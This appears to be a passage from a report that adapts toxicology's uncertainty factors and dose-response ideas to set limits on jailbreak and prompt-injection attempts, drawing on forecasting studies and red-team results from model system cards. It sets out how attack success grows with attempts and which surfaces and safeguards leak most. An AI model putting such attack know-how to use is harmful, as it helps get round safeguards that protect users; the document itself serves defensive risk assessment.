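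A precise estimate for one wording of a request is also a poor guide to other wordings. When Angell and colleagues had another model paraphrase each request 25 times, with no attempt to make the wording more effective, the probability of harm often changed by several orders of magnitude. For one request about spreading xenophobia, it went from about 1 in 8 million to 28%. A forecast for deployment therefore has to cover the whole range of queries, including wordings that nobody has tried.

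### Forecasting the most dangerous query

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, borrowed a method from extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that hydrologists use to estimate hundred-year floods from shorter records. Their starting point is that a query that fails once may still have a small chance of working. They call this chance the query's elicitation probability, p, and convert it to a score:

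score = −ln(−ln p)

Under fairly general conditions, the highest of many random values follows one of three known distributions. Jones and colleagues assume that the scores lead to the one called the Gumbel distribution. In that case the upper tail is a straight line on a logarithmic scale:

ln(share of queries scoring above s) ≈ a × s + b

The method fits a line with parameters a and b to the ten highest test scores and extends it. To forecast for a deployment of 100,000 queries, it reads off the score that one query in 100,000 should exceed. It derives three measures of risk from the line.

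| Measure | Definition |
|---|---|
| Worst-query risk | The highest elicitation probability among n queries |
| Behaviour frequency | The share of queries whose elicitation probability exceeds a threshold, such as 50% |
| Aggregate risk | The chance that at least one of n queries produces the harmful output when each gets one reply |

The measures can give very different results. If each of 100,000 queries has a 1 in 100,000 chance of producing harm, the worst-query risk is 0.001% and no query comes near a 50% threshold, but the aggregate risk is 63%.

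For the main test, Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 queries about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics. They divided the queries into small evaluation sets and larger deployment sets, and ran them on two Claude models and their base models. To save compute, they mostly measured the probability of a specific harmful sentence, which they could calculate without sampling replies.

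Of the misuse forecasts that used 900 queries to predict the worst-query risk among 90,000, 86% were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the sizes tested, from 100 to 1,000 evaluation queries and 10,000 to 90,000 deployment queries, the share was 72%. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If those two figures describe the same forecasts, the 28% that missed must have been wrong by an average factor of at least 3,000. A developer relying on a single forecast could not tell whether it was one of them.

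Underestimates are the more dangerous error, because they make a model look safer than it is. The Gumbel method underestimated the worst-query risk in 34% of cases, while a simpler baseline, which fitted a log-normal curve to all the queries instead of only the top ten, did so in 72%. The gap was wider for behaviour frequency, where the Gumbel forecasts were off by about 0.8 orders of magnitude and the baseline's by more than 3. Biroli's log-normal model of repeated attempts applies the curve to a different quantity, and its forecasts depend on the hardest goals, at the opposite end of the distribution, so the baseline's errors don't count against it.

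In a smaller experiment that was closer to a real attack test, Jones and colleagues sampled at least 100 replies from Claude 3.5 Haiku to each of 10,000 queries and checked them for a telltale keyword. The average error in forecasts of worst-query risk fell to 0.17 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 1.5. When no query in the evaluation succeeded more than half the time but one in the deployment did, the forecast gave warning in 75% of cases.

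### Why the forecast can be too low

Schwarzer and Niekum tested the Gumbel method on real prompts marked as toxic in a public collection of chatbot conversations. They defined a harmful response as one that began with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. In one example, chosen because the error was large, they used 250 prompts to forecast the worst of 2,050, about eight times as many. That forecast was 1.8 orders of magnitude, or about sixtyfold, too low.

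They trace the errors to three causes. The first is chance, which affects every model alike and tends to push the forecast up when it is based on the ten highest scores. The second is a tail that curves away from the straight line, which can push the forecast either way. The third is a rare kind of query that the test missed, which always pushes the forecast down. They built an example in which a model has to keep a password secret and 0.32% of the prompts come from an especially effective attack. A test of 44 prompts usually contained none of these, while a deployment set of 891 usually contained at least one.

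Jones and colleagues' forecasts were too high more often than too low, partly because of how the method places the top scores on the line. That bias does not reliably protect against a kind of query that is missing from the test, and Schwarzer and Niekum likewise advise against treating overprediction as a safety margin. A developer can add a margin deliberately once the forecast is accurate.

Their own remedy is to fine-tune the model, rather than change the forecasting method, so that the highest scores in deployment lie closer to the line fitted in the test. In the password game, this reduced the squared forecast error about sixtyfold and made leaks far rarer. The largest model had 8 billion parameters. They also warn that training a model against a risk score can make the score a worse measure of safety.

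### Forecasting repeated attempts on the same goals

Feng and colleagues' SABER method deals with the other kind of growth, in which attackers make more attempts on a fixed list of goals. It used 100 attempts on each of 159 goals to forecast the success rate at 1,000 attempts, with a mean error of 1.66 percentage points across twelve combinations of attack, model and judge. The baseline's mean error was 12.04 points. It assumed that each goal's true success rate equalled the observed rate, so it treated any goal that had survived 100 attempts as unbreakable.

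The largest SABER error was 6.05 points, for random text changes on GPT-4.1-mini, where the forecast was 82.5% and the true rate was 88.6%. In half of the combinations the true rate was above 97%, which leaves little room for an error in percentage points, so the share of unbroken goals is a stricter measure. For the attack Jailbreak-R1 on Llama 3.1 8B, under one judge, the forecast was only 2.3 points too low, but it implied that 3.6% of goals would remain unbroken when the true figure was 1.3%. Nine of the twelve forecasts were too low and two were too high, so the method tends to underestimate the risk, which is the more dangerous kind of error.

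Feng and colleagues have released SABER as free software. It can also estimate how many attempts an attacker needs to reach a given success rate, which a provider would want to know when setting a limit. In three tests that started from 200 attempts per goal, the estimate for a 95% success rate was within 20% of the true number. However, the true numbers were all below 500, so none of these tests required extrapolating very far.

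Biroli extrapolated further, from 100 random variants of each request to 10,000, on two small Qwen models. His forecasts of the share of requests still unbroken were off by a factor of about 1.2 on average, while a Beta curve like SABER's, fitted to the same data, was off by a factor of about 1.7 on one model and 1.9 on the other. His law was also more accurate than the Beta curve when he fitted it to half of the requests and forecast the other half.

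The experiment tests the curve's shape better than it tests forecasting from small samples. Biroli used 30,000 replies per request to predict the outcome of 10,000 attempts, whereas Feng and colleagues used only a tenth as many attempts as their forecasts covered.

### A worked forecast

The version of SABER that worked best in most cases starts from a measured success rate and extends it with a power law:

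success within N attempts = 1 − (1 − success within n attempts) × (n / N)^α

For Claude Opus 4.5, the starting point is 63% at n = 100, which leaves 37% of goals unbroken. SABER normally estimates α from the successes on each goal. Anthropic didn't publish those, but the unbroken share fell from 66.4% at 10 attempts to 37% at 100, which implies an exponent of about 0.25. The forecasts are then:

1,000 attempts: 1 − 0.37 × (1/10)^0.25 = 79%

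10,000 attempts: 1 − 0.37 × (1/100)^0.25 = 88%

Both α and the starting rate are uncertain. The Beta curve that matches the published rates at 1 and 100 attempts has an α of 0.37, which would raise the forecasts to 84% and 93%. The starting rate of 63% comes from a benchmark with 44 scenarios, so its 95% interval extends about 14 points either way. With that sampling error alone, the rate at 1,000 attempts could be anywhere from 71% to 87%. Feng and colleagues' interval for this formula wouldn't include this error, because they allow for error in α but treat the starting rate as exact.

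A bigger problem is that the exponent may not stay at 0.25. On one of Biroli's models, Qwen2.5-7B, it was 0.24 at 100 attempts under the stricter judge, almost the same as the value for Opus 4.5. It then rose to 0.53 at 1,000 attempts and 0.65 at 3,000, or by about 0.28 for each tenfold increase. If the exponent for Opus 4.5 rose at that rate from 0.25, the unbroken share after x tenfold increases beyond 100 attempts would be:

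0.37 × 10^−(0.25x + 0.14x²)

The table compares this with a fixed exponent and with a ceiling, under which the remaining 37% of goals are unbreakable.

| Attempts per goal | Fixed exponent | Drifting exponent | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 63% | 63% |
| 1,000 | 79% | 85% | 63% |
| 10,000 | 88% | 97% | 63% |
| 100,000 | 93% | 99.6% | 63% |
| Attempts needed for 95% | about 300,000 | about 5,700 | never reached |

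The fixed and drifting forecasts are only six points apart at 1,000 attempts, but their answers to the provider's question differ by a factor of about 50. Because the curve is so flat, small errors in the success rate become large errors in the number of attempts. Even in the fixed forecast, lowering the exponent from 0.25 to 0.20 would raise the attempts needed for a 95% success rate from 300,000 to more than 2 million, and raising it to 0.30 would reduce them to about 80,000.

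The drift in this example comes from a small model under a different kind of attack, so the table shows how sensitive the forecast is but not which column is right for Opus 4.5.

### When the attacks come from somewhere else

All these forecasting methods assume that attacks in deployment come from the same source as those in the test. The main experiments met this assumption by design. Feng and colleagues drew their 100 attempts at random from the 10,000 they had already made on each goal, and Jones and colleagues split a single pool of queries in two. Angell and colleagues successfully forecast the worst case among unseen queries, but they had divided 7,725 paraphrases of 309 requests at random, so nearly every request had paraphrases in both parts.

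The assumption is already a problem for Opus 4.5. A hundred attempts nearly used up the benchmark's stored attacks, so too few remain for the next 900. The 79% forecast applies to a hypothetical larger collection of the same quality, whereas a real attacker would have to write new attacks or use other people's.

A forecast can become less accurate when the queries come from a different source. When Schwarzer and Niekum fitted the line to the mildest family of prompts in the password game and used it to forecast the others, the squared error rose from 3.08 to 13.83. They also proved that two sources of queries can be almost identical by common statistical measures and still differ by any amount in their extremes, if the deployment is large enough. A developer therefore can't justify a forecast by showing that test queries resemble real ones on average. The uncertainty factors are meant to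 allow for attacks unlike those tested.

Testers can catch some failures before release by holding back part of their data or refitting the curve as attempts accumulate, but others appear only in use. Jones and colleagues suggest tracking the highest elicitation probability among real queries as a running measure of how close a model is to producing a given harm.

| Sign that a forecast has failed | Likely reason |
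|---|---|
| The success rate on held-back attempts falls outside the forecast interval | The curve has the wrong shape, or the interval leaves out a source of error |
| The exponent rises each time testers add attempts and refit | Success will grow faster than a power law predicts |
| The exponent falls towards zero | Some goals may be unbreakable, or the stored attacks are running out |
| Removing one or two goals changes the forecast sharply | The list has too few hard goals |
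| A stricter judge gives a very different forecast | False positives are shaping the tail |
| Real queries score well above the extended line | The tail is heavier than assumed, or the test missed a kind of query |
| Successes in use cluster in a type of attack that the test lacked | The source of the attacks has changed |

Biroli's experiments include a case of the fifth kind. His main judge eventually marked all 400 requests as successful against the smaller Qwen model. But people who read a sample of the flagged replies to the 20 hardest requests found that almost none were harmful, so the forecast for the far end of that curve mostly predicted the judge's mistakes.

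After release, a provider sees only the successful attacks that its monitoring catches or that someone reports. A lack of warning signs is therefore weak evidence that a forecast is still accurate, especially for attacks that evade the monitoring. If a warning sign appears, the provider can more safely base a limit on the highest volume that testers have measured than on a new curve fitted to the old data.

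## Choosing uncertainty factors

A forecast from test results covers only the attacks, the product and the model version that testers measured. Toxicologists allow for similar gaps with uncertainty factors, which began as a convention and were later supported by data. AI developers have no such convention, and the attack results they have published so far would make one hard to defend.

### The factor of 100

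In 1954 Lehman and Fitzhugh, of the US Food and Drug Administration, recommended dividing the highest dose with no observed effect in animals by 100, as *Current practice and recommendations* recounts. Martin, Scholze and Kortenkamp (2013), in *Dispelling urban myths about default uncertainty factors in chemical risk assessment*, call the number arbitrary. Toxicologists at first expected it to cover differences between animals and people, differences among people, and the possibility that chemicals in food would strengthen one another's effects. By the early 1980s they had dropped the allowance for mixtures but kept the factor at 100, which they explained as 10 × 10.

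Dourson and Stara reviewed the evidence for the two factors of 10 in 1983. For differences between individuals, they used the dose-response slopes from 490 lethality tests in rats to calculate how far one would have to lower a dose that kills half the animals to reduce deaths to 0.13%. Dividing the dose by 10 was enough for 92% of the chemicals. For differences between species, they found that rats tolerated about 12 times as much of various poisonous metal compounds as people did, but the ratio ranged from 2.5 to 152. Ten was therefore a reasonable middle value for species differences but well short of the worst case. The data on individual differences came from rat deaths, which are a poor guide to milder effects in people.

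In the early 1990s Renwick split each ten again. One part covers toxicokinetics, meaning how the body absorbs, distributes, breaks down and excretes a substance. The other covers toxicodynamics, meaning how the tissues react to whatever reaches them. The World Health Organization's chemical safety programme adopted a modified version:

| Gap | Toxicokinetics | Toxicodynamics | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
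| From animals to people | 4.0 | 2.5 | 10 |
| Among people | 3.16 | 3.16 | 10 |

The split lets assessors replace part of a default with a measurement. If a study showed that people clear the invented solvent from their bodies exactly as rats do, the 4.0 would become 1. The total factor would then fall from 100 to 25, and the exposure limit would rise from 0.5 to 2 mg/kg per day.

Measurements can also raise the factor. Some people inherit a weak version of a liver enzyme called CYP2D6. Martin and colleagues cite an estimate that protecting 99% of them could require a factor of up to 52 for toxicokinetics alone, compared with the default of 3.16. Renwick conceded that his limited data could justify a factor of 10 for toxicokinetic differences between species, but he chose smaller values that multiplied to 100, partly to avoid "a cataclysmic re-evaluation of all possible toxicants".

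### Factors for weaker studies

Assessors add further factors when a study is too short, finds effects at every dose or doesn't test for some kinds of harm. The European Food Safety Authority revised its advice on these factors in October 2026. In *Guidance on default values and uncertainty factors*, Bennekou, Allende and colleagues (2026) recommend a factor of 2 for extrapolating from a 90-day study to lifetime exposure. In the comparisons they reviewed, the no-effect level in shorter studies was typically 1 to 2.5 times the level in longer ones, and much of that difference was due to study design.

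If even the lowest dose caused harm and the data can't support a benchmark dose, they recommend dividing the lowest dose by the ratio between successive doses. For doses of 10, 30 and 90 mg/kg, the factor would be 3. They advise against this if the study had only one dose or if the lowest dose already produced the maximum response.

Bennekou and colleagues give no default factor for missing studies, such as a test of effects on fertility. They say assessors should first try to get the data, and otherwise choose a factor by expert judgement and justify it. They also kept the factor of 100, because regulators around the world use it and changing it would need international agreement, but they want an international group of experts to re-examine its basis.

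### How much protection a product of factors gives

Critics argue that multiplying several cautious factors assumes the worst case for every factor at once, which makes the resulting limits far too strict. Martin and colleagues reply that toxicologists chose the default values as adequate, not as worst cases, and that nobody can tell how strict a limit is without first stating how much protection it should give. They compare several estimates of how often a factor of 100 would be too small for extrapolating from rodents. The estimates range from under 5% of chemicals to nearly 40%, largely because the analysts assumed different distributions for the factors.

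The protection an uncertainty factor provides also depends on the slope of the dose-response curve. Suppose a dose harms 10% of animals and an assessor divides it by 10. On a one-hit curve, the smaller dose still harms about 1%. On a log-logistic curve with a steepness of 3, it harms about 0.01%. The same factor therefore leaves about a hundred times more risk on the first curve than on the second, and a reader can't tell from the exposure limit alone which curve applies.

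The World Health Organization's alternative replaces each fixed factor with a probability distribution. According to the European authority's *Guidance on risk–benefit assessment of foods*, assessors first choose a size of effect and a share of the population. They then combine the uncertainty in the point of departure with the uncertainty in every factor to get a distribution for the dose at which that share of people would suffer an effect at least that large. A spreadsheet called APROBA does an approximate version of this calculation. Chiu and Slob (2015), in *A Unified Probabilistic Framework for Dose–Response Assessment of Human Health Effects*, extended the approach to yes-or-no effects by treating them as the visible result of a continuous change in each individual.

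The arithmetic is simple if the factors are independent and their logarithms follow normal distributions. The middle values multiply, while the spreads combine on a logarithmic scale:

combined spread = √(spread₁² + spread₂² + …)

If two factors each have a 95th percentile 10 times their median, multiplying those percentiles gives 100 times the median of the product. The product's 95th percentile is only 26 times its median, because the two factors are rarely both extreme for the same chemical.

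A probabilistic analysis can also justify a factor below 1. In *Re‐evaluation of the risks to public health*, the European authority reassessed bisphenol A, a chemical used in plastics, and allowed for an extra factor below 1 in case the point of departure was too cautious. But the analysis needs a distribution for every factor, and toxicologists can estimate these distributions only because they have compared hundreds of chemicals across species and studies.

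### What a factor for AI would have to divide

*The Future of Uncertainty Factors With In Vitro Studies Using Human Cells* separates the five uncertainty factors that the EPA typically uses by what they do. Two of them lower the projected risk, while the other three convert the dose-response curve that was measured into the one that is needed. Most of the candidate factors for AI would also convert curves, for instance from a coding assistant's to a web browser's. But AI testers, unlike toxicologists, can usually measure the curve they need.

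If they do use a factor, it has to divide the number of attempts. Published comparisons nearly always give success rates at a fixed number of attempts, and a ratio of success rates can be very different from a ratio of doses. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) has a clear example. Gray Swan built a stronger version of its automated attacker for tasks in which the model operates a computer through its graphical interface. Against Opus 4.6 without extended reasoning, the two versions compare as follows:

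| Measure | Original attacker | Stronger attacker | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success at 1 attempt | 0.29% | 20.0% | 69 |
| Success within 200 attempts | 7.14% | 85.7% | 12 |
| Attempts needed for a 10% response | more than 200 | at most 1 | more than 200 |

Only the last ratio could serve as an uncertainty factor. It is the largest because attack curves flatten as attempts increase. The first two ratios are also imprecise because the original attacker's 7.14% success rate comes from a single scenario out of 14.

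### From static attack sets to adaptive attackers

A static attack set can't adapt to the model's defences, so a developer who tested with one might want a factor for attackers who do. The system card for Claude Opus 4.8 (May 2026) permits a rough estimate. Anthropic reports that static attacks succeeded in 9.6% of scenarios within 100 attempts when the model had reasoning switched on, so a 10% response would take slightly more than 100 attempts. Gray Swan's adaptive attacker had a 7% success rate per attempt in coding and would need about two attempts, which suggests a factor of around 50.

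The comparison has several flaws. The stored attacks targeted an agent using various software tools, while the adaptive attacker targeted a coding agent. Gray Swan had also trained the adaptive attacker on the 40 scenarios it used for the test, though against older models. An attacker that had never seen the scenarios would probably have done worse.

Static results can change even when the model doesn't. The Opus 4.6 card reports an attack success rate of 16.5% within 100 attempts for Opus 4.5 without extended reasoning, compared with 63% in Anthropic's original chart. Anthropic and Gray Swan had corrected grading errors, and the newer figure also excludes attacks by the user and covers only 19 scenarios.

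The increase was larger in browser tests. Attacks on Opus 4.8 had a success rate close to zero in Anthropic's earlier automated test, so the company asked professional red-teamers, who attack systems to find their weaknesses, to develop new attacks in more complex web environments. The new attacks succeeded in 31.5% of attempts. The red-teamers had developed them against Opus 4.7, so even these attacks were not adapted to Opus 4.8.

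An uncertainty factor of 50 would have been far too small for a developer who relied on the earlier browser test. This evidence doesn't support any factor for extrapolating from a static test to an adaptive attacker, even before considering attackers who keep learning after release, so the point of departure has to come from the adaptive test.

### From one surface to another

A surface is a setting in which people use the model, such as a coding tool or a web browser. Opus 4.6 resisted attacks much better in coding than in the graphical interface. In coding, Gray Swan's attacker did not succeed in any scenario within 200 attempts. In the graphical interface, with reasoning on and no extra safeguards, the stronger attacker succeeded on 17.8% of first attempts and at least once in 78.6% of scenarios within 200 attempts.

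A developer who had tested only the coding tool might ask how many times more vulnerable the graphical interface is. The ratio would be 17.8% divided by zero, which is undefined. Replacing the zero with a small number doesn't help, because the choice of number determines the answer. With 0.01% the ratio is 1,780, and with 0.001% it is 17,800.

The data support a lower bound on the ratio. The coding results come in steps of 2.5 percentage points, which fits a set of 40 scenarios. If none of the 40 broke, the true share could be as high as 7.2% (the upper 95% limit). The graphical interface would then be at least 11 times as vulnerable as coding at 200 attempts, if its measured 78.6% is taken as exact. But a cautious limit must use the largest plausible ratio, and a measured zero for coding puts no upper bound on that ratio.

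Results for other models make a general surface factor look even less plausible. The table gives single-attempt success rates with reasoning on and no extra safeguards. The first three rows come from the February system card and the rest from the May one.

| Model | Coding | Graphical interface | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 18.3% | 41.8% | 2.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.3% | 28.0% | 93 |
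| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.0% | 17.8% | undefined |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 12.71% | 12.0% | 0.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 2.34% | 0.46% | 0.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 7.03% | 7.14% | 1.0 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 0.0% | 0.43% | undefined |

Much of the variation probably comes from the attackers. In February, the graphical interface was tested with the stronger attacker. By May, Gray Swan had trained a stronger one for coding too, and for Opus 4.8 the gap between coding and the graphical interface disappeared. With reasoning on, Opus 4.6 had scored 0% in the graphical interface against the original attacker. Anthropic cautions that the graphical test used simplified scenarios in which the model always came across the hidden instructions, so real success rates would probably be lower.

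A single surface factor would therefore mix the difficulty of the surface with the strength of whichever attacker the testers had. Developers should test every surface they intend to release and treat any untested surface as having no established limit.

### Credit for safeguards

Testers often attack a model without the extra protections that surround it in a product. A developer could then argue for a factor below 1, since the safeguards should allow more attempts before harm occurs. Anthropic tested Opus 4.8 both ways on three surfaces, with reasoning on:

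| Surface | Successful attempts, without and with safeguards | Reduction | Broken scenarios, without and with safeguards | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Browser | 31.5% and 0.5% | 63-fold | 62.8% and 3.9% | 16-fold |
| Coding | 7.03% and 2.09% | 3.4-fold | 57.5% and 37.5% | 1.5-fold |
| Graphical interface | 7.14% and 5.11% | 1.4-fold | 50.0% and 57.1% | none |

Each browser scenario received 10 attempts, and every other scenario received 200. The apparent increase in the last row came from one scenario in which no attempt succeeded without safeguards and one in 200 succeeded with them. Anthropic does not regard the increase as a real change.

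A credit based on the browser results would be far too large for a coding agent. It would also be wrong for other models in the same browser, because the safeguards cut successful attempts about 10-fold for Opus 4.7 but only about twofold for Sonnet 4.6. With reasoning switched off, no attack on Opus 4.8 succeeded once the safeguards were on, so the measured reduction has no finite value. Zero broken scenarios out of 129 is still compatible with a true share of up to 2.3%.

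The credit also depends on how customers reach the model. The 0.5% applies to Anthropic's own browser products, and VentureBeat points out that companies building on the model through its programming interface don't get those safeguards automatically. A measured credit is defensible only for the model, surface and version of the safeguards that were tested. Once testers have measured that protected system, they can take the point of departure from it directly instead of applying a credit.

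### From the test team to the public

Toxicologists divide by 10 because some people are more sensitive than average. Similarly, some members of the public may attack an AI model more skilfully than the testers did. The average member of the public may well be less skilled than the testers. For example, all the volunteers in the email challenge failed. A factor based on average attackers could therefore be below 1, but a provider has to worry about the most capable ones. Toxicologists face the same difficulty with the liver enzyme, where a factor that suits most people can be far too small for a distinct minority.

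Anthropic and Gray Swan came closer to public conditions with a one-week contest in the spring of 2026, in which expert attackers competed for prizes against anonymised models. Across the 12 scenarios, Opus 4.8 was less robust than Opus 4.7 and more robust than Sonnet 4.6. The automated coding and graphical tests gave the same order, which is some evidence that internal tests rank models correctly. The contest doesn't provide a ratio between testers and the public, because the participants were experts and the scenarios were new. The rules also lowered the success rate, since each participant could score at most one success per scenario on each model but could fail any number of times.

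To calculate a ratio, a developer would need the public's success rate on the same goals that the testers attacked. Providers rarely know how many attempts failed, or even which ordinary-looking requests were attacks. A published jailbreak shows that somebody succeeded, but not how often attacks succeed. Testers may also have no successes to compare against. For example, FAR.AI's testers failed to break the safeguards on Claude Fable 5, so their success rate was zero, and no ratio could be calculated even if someone broke the safeguards later.

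This factor has the best justification of all the candidates and the least data. Developers can't test a model with the general public before release, so some allowance has to remain even after excellent testing. Any number for it would be a judgement, like the European authority's factors for missing studies, and the developer should label it as one.

### From the tested model to a revised one

Developers often replace a model within months, and might want to reuse the existing limit for the new model, divided by a factor to allow for possible regressions. The table compares the share of successful attempts before and after two updates, with reasoning on and no extra safeguards.

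| Update | Surface | Before | After | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | Browser | 6.40% | 0.29% | 0.05 |
| Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | Graphical interface | 28.0% | 17.8% | 0.6 |
| Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | Coding | 0.3% | 0.0% | 0 |
| Opus 4.7 to 4.8 | Browser | 40.0% | 31.5% | 0.8 |
| Opus 4.7 to 4.8 | Graphical interface | 0.46% | 7.14% | 16 |
| Opus 4.7 to 4.8 | Coding | 2.34% | 7.03% | 3 |

Four of the six comparisons show an improvement, though the browser result for Opus 4.8 overstates it because the red-teamers had developed those attacks against its predecessor. The ratio of 16 understates the regression in the graphical interface. Opus 4.7 had not reached a 10% response after 200 attempts, whereas Opus 4.8 would reach it after about two, so a limit based on a 10% response would need an uncertainty factor above 100.

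Updated safeguards can also change the results in either direction. For Opus 4.5 in the browser, Anthropic reports that the old safeguards reduced successful attempts only from 8.0% to 7.6%, while improved ones reduced them to 1.4%. In tests of Opus 4.6, a later version of the safeguards failed in three of 389 scenarios instead of one, a difference that could easily be chance, but it raised 15 times fewer false alarms in real use.

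If updates were random draws from one distribution, the next would have a one in seven chance of a worse ratio than any of these six. But the six comparisons cover only two updates, so they provide even less assurance. The next update, Opus 5, was much better. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that the attack success rate within 15 attempts on a Gray Swan test fell from 5.5% to 2.0%. A developer couldn't have known in advance whether the update would be better or worse, and rerunning an automated test takes far less time than repeating a two-year rat study. A factor for revisions is therefore defensible only as a temporary measure during the retest.

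### Multiplying four factors

Despite these objections, suppose a developer has tested a coding agent with a static attack set and found a point of departure of 10,000 attempts. The developer wants to set a limit for a revised model that the public will use through a graphical interface. The table gives a point value and a range for each of the four gaps.

| Gap | Point value | Range | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
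| Static to adaptive | 50 | 5 to 500 | The Opus 4.8 comparison, with a guessed range |
| Coding to graphical interface | 4.2 | 0.2 to 90 | Lowest and highest defined ratios |
| Test team to public | 10 | 1 to 100 | A guess |
| Tested to revised model | 0.9 | 0.05 to 16 | Lowest and highest ratios above zero |

The point values are the middles of the ranges on a logarithmic scale. Multiplying them gives:

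50 × 4.2 × 10 × 0.9 ≈ 1,900

10,000 ÷ 1,900 ≈ 5 attempts

The ranges for the four uncertainty factors are too wide to support a policy limit as precise as five attempts. Multiplying the lowest values gives 0.05, which corresponds to a limit of 200,000 attempts, and multiplying the highest gives 72 million, which corresponds to about one seven-thousandth of an attempt.

The probabilistic method gives a narrower range. If each factor's range covers the middle 90% of its distribution and the factors are independent, the combined factor has a 90% probability of lying between about 9.5 and 380,000. This puts the limit between about 1,000 attempts and 0.03 of an attempt. A developer who wanted 95% confidence would have to use the lower limit, which would allow no attempts.

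Even this calculation is generous. Two of the ranges treat ratios of single-attempt success rates as ratios of doses, which is correct only on a one-hit curve. The factors also overlap, because part of the gap between coding and the graphical interface came from a stronger attacker, which the first factor already accounts for. The calculation also leaves out the two undefined surface ratios, one of which belongs to a model that nobody had broken in coding, the kind a developer would most like to release.

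It would be better for the developer to replace factors with measurements, as toxicologists do when they learn how people process a particular chemical. If the developer ran an adaptive attacker against the revised model in the graphical interface, it would no longer need three of the four factors. The point of departure would probably fall, perhaps to 200 attempts. Dividing by the remaining factor of 10 for the public would give a limit of 20 attempts, with a range from 2 to 200. That range still rests on a guess, but its upper end is 100 times its lower end, instead of 40,000 times.

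## Deciding whether any exposure is safe and what risk is tolerable

Dividing a point of departure by uncertainty factors gives a safe dose only if a safe dose exists. Toxicologists believe that many poisons have one. For radiation and many carcinogens, they usually assume that every exposure adds some risk, so regulators must decide how much risk to accept. A developer who sets a limit of 20 attempts needs to know which case applies, because attackers who stay below the limit may have no chance of success or a small one.

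### Harms with and without a threshold

The body can repair or make up for small amounts of damage. A liver that loses a few cells to a solvent grows new ones, and illness begins only when cells die faster than the liver replaces them. The dose at which this happens is the threshold, and toxicologists use uncertainty factors to keep even sensitive people below it.

The one-hit model assumes that one damaged cell is enough to start a tumour. If so, cancer may have no threshold, and only a dose of zero removes the risk. The strictest response is to allow no exposure. The Delaney Clause of 1958 did this for food additives by barring US regulators from approving any that caused cancer in people or animals at any dose. Bogen's *Elicitation* essay recounts that when the Food and Drug Administration used the clause to ban artificial sweeteners, critics complained that the rats in the studies had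 received unrealistic amounts.

The usual alternative is a virtually safe dose, at which the extra lifetime risk is so small, often one in a million, that regulators treat it as negligible. Toxicologists commonly estimate it by drawing a straight line from the BMDL down to zero. In the solvent example, the BMDL of 50 mg/kg corresponds to an extra risk of 10%. If the solvent caused cancer, the virtually safe dose would be:

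50 mg/kg × (0.000001 ÷ 0.1) = 0.0005 mg/kg per day

That is a thousandth of the 0.5 mg/kg limit calculated from the same data with a factor of 100. The difference comes entirely from an assumption about doses too low for any practical experiment to test.

American radiation rules combine the two approaches. When the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) last overhauled them in 1991, it assumed that the chance of cancer rises in a straight line from zero dose (the linear no-threshold model) and that staying below known thresholds prevents radiation's other effects. It also assumed that a larger dose makes cancer more likely but no more severe. Beyer and colleagues found a similar pattern in jailbreaks, where extra effort turned refusals into compliance but did not make the compliant answers much more harmful.

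### Why attack curves usually have no threshold

A language model writes a reply one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, drawing each from a probability distribution. In the standard design, every token has a nonzero probability, so every possible reply does too, including harmful ones. If the probability of a harmful reply on the first attempt is p, the risk at the smallest possible dose, one attempt, is p.

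Providers can remove some of these chances by discarding unlikely tokens or always choosing the most likely one. The model may then refuse a particular prompt every time. But an attacker can reword the prompt, and in tests by Angell and colleagues, rewording sharply changed the chance of a harmful answer.

A curve without a threshold can still describe a negligible risk. If each attempt had a one in a million billion chance of success, a billion attempts would have only a one in a million chance of producing a success. Measured rates are much higher. Against Claude Opus 5 without extra safeguards, stored prompt injection attacks succeeded 0.2% of the time on the first attempt. At that rate, keeping the risk to one in a million would mean allowing one two-thousandth of an attempt. To show that a single attempt is virtually safe by that standard, testers would need about 3 million failed attempts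 in a row, according to the rule of three.

Extrapolating in a straight line down to zero, as toxicologists do, is also less cautious for attacks. Attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 achieved 63% of their goals within 100 attempts, so a straight line from there to zero gives a success rate of 0.63% on the first attempt. The measured rate was 4.7%, because the curve is steepest at the start. Testers should therefore measure the success rate at one attempt instead of extrapolating it from results at higher numbers of attempts.

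### Blocked actions and harms that need several successes

A safeguard outside the model can sometimes reduce the risk to zero. Suppose the software around an email agent sends messages only to addresses the user has approved, and the agent can't change the list. Even if an attacker persuaded the model a thousand times to forward the inbox to a stranger, the software would block every message, so there would be no reason to limit attempts at this attack.

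The guarantee covers only that route and depends on the software having no bugs. If the agent can also post to websites, the attacker may get the messages out that way. A classifier that looks for suspicious requests gives no such guarantee, because it makes mistakes. Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025) argued in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* that developers should not count on guardrails when setting some thresholds, since attackers could get around virtually all of them. That now looks too sweeping for hosted models, because FAR.AI's testers failed to break the safeguards on two of them in 2026. The argument remains strong when applied to open-weight models, because users can remove any outer software.

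A real threshold appears when a harm requires several separate successes and the attacker can keep each one while working on the next. The table assumes that every attempt has an independent 1% chance of success.

| Attempts | Harm needs one success | Harm needs three successes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0 |
| 3 | 3% | 0.0001% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 0.01% |
| 100 | 63% | 7.9% |
| 300 | 95% | 58% |

With fewer than three attempts, the harm in the last column is impossible, and at ten it is still very unlikely. But going from ten attempts to 100 multiplies the risk by several hundred. Testers who stopped at ten would probably see no harm and could wrongly conclude that the curve is flat.

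If an attacker needs several successes in a single run, their chances multiply into one smaller chance, and there is no threshold. The same happens when a filter sits in front of a model. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* models a cyberattack as a series of stages that must all succeed. Five stages with a 50% chance each would give the attacker about a 3% chance per run. The paper treats alternative routes differently, because the attacker needs only one to work. If phishing and a software flaw each offer a 10% chance of getting into a network, an attacker who tries both has a 19% chance.

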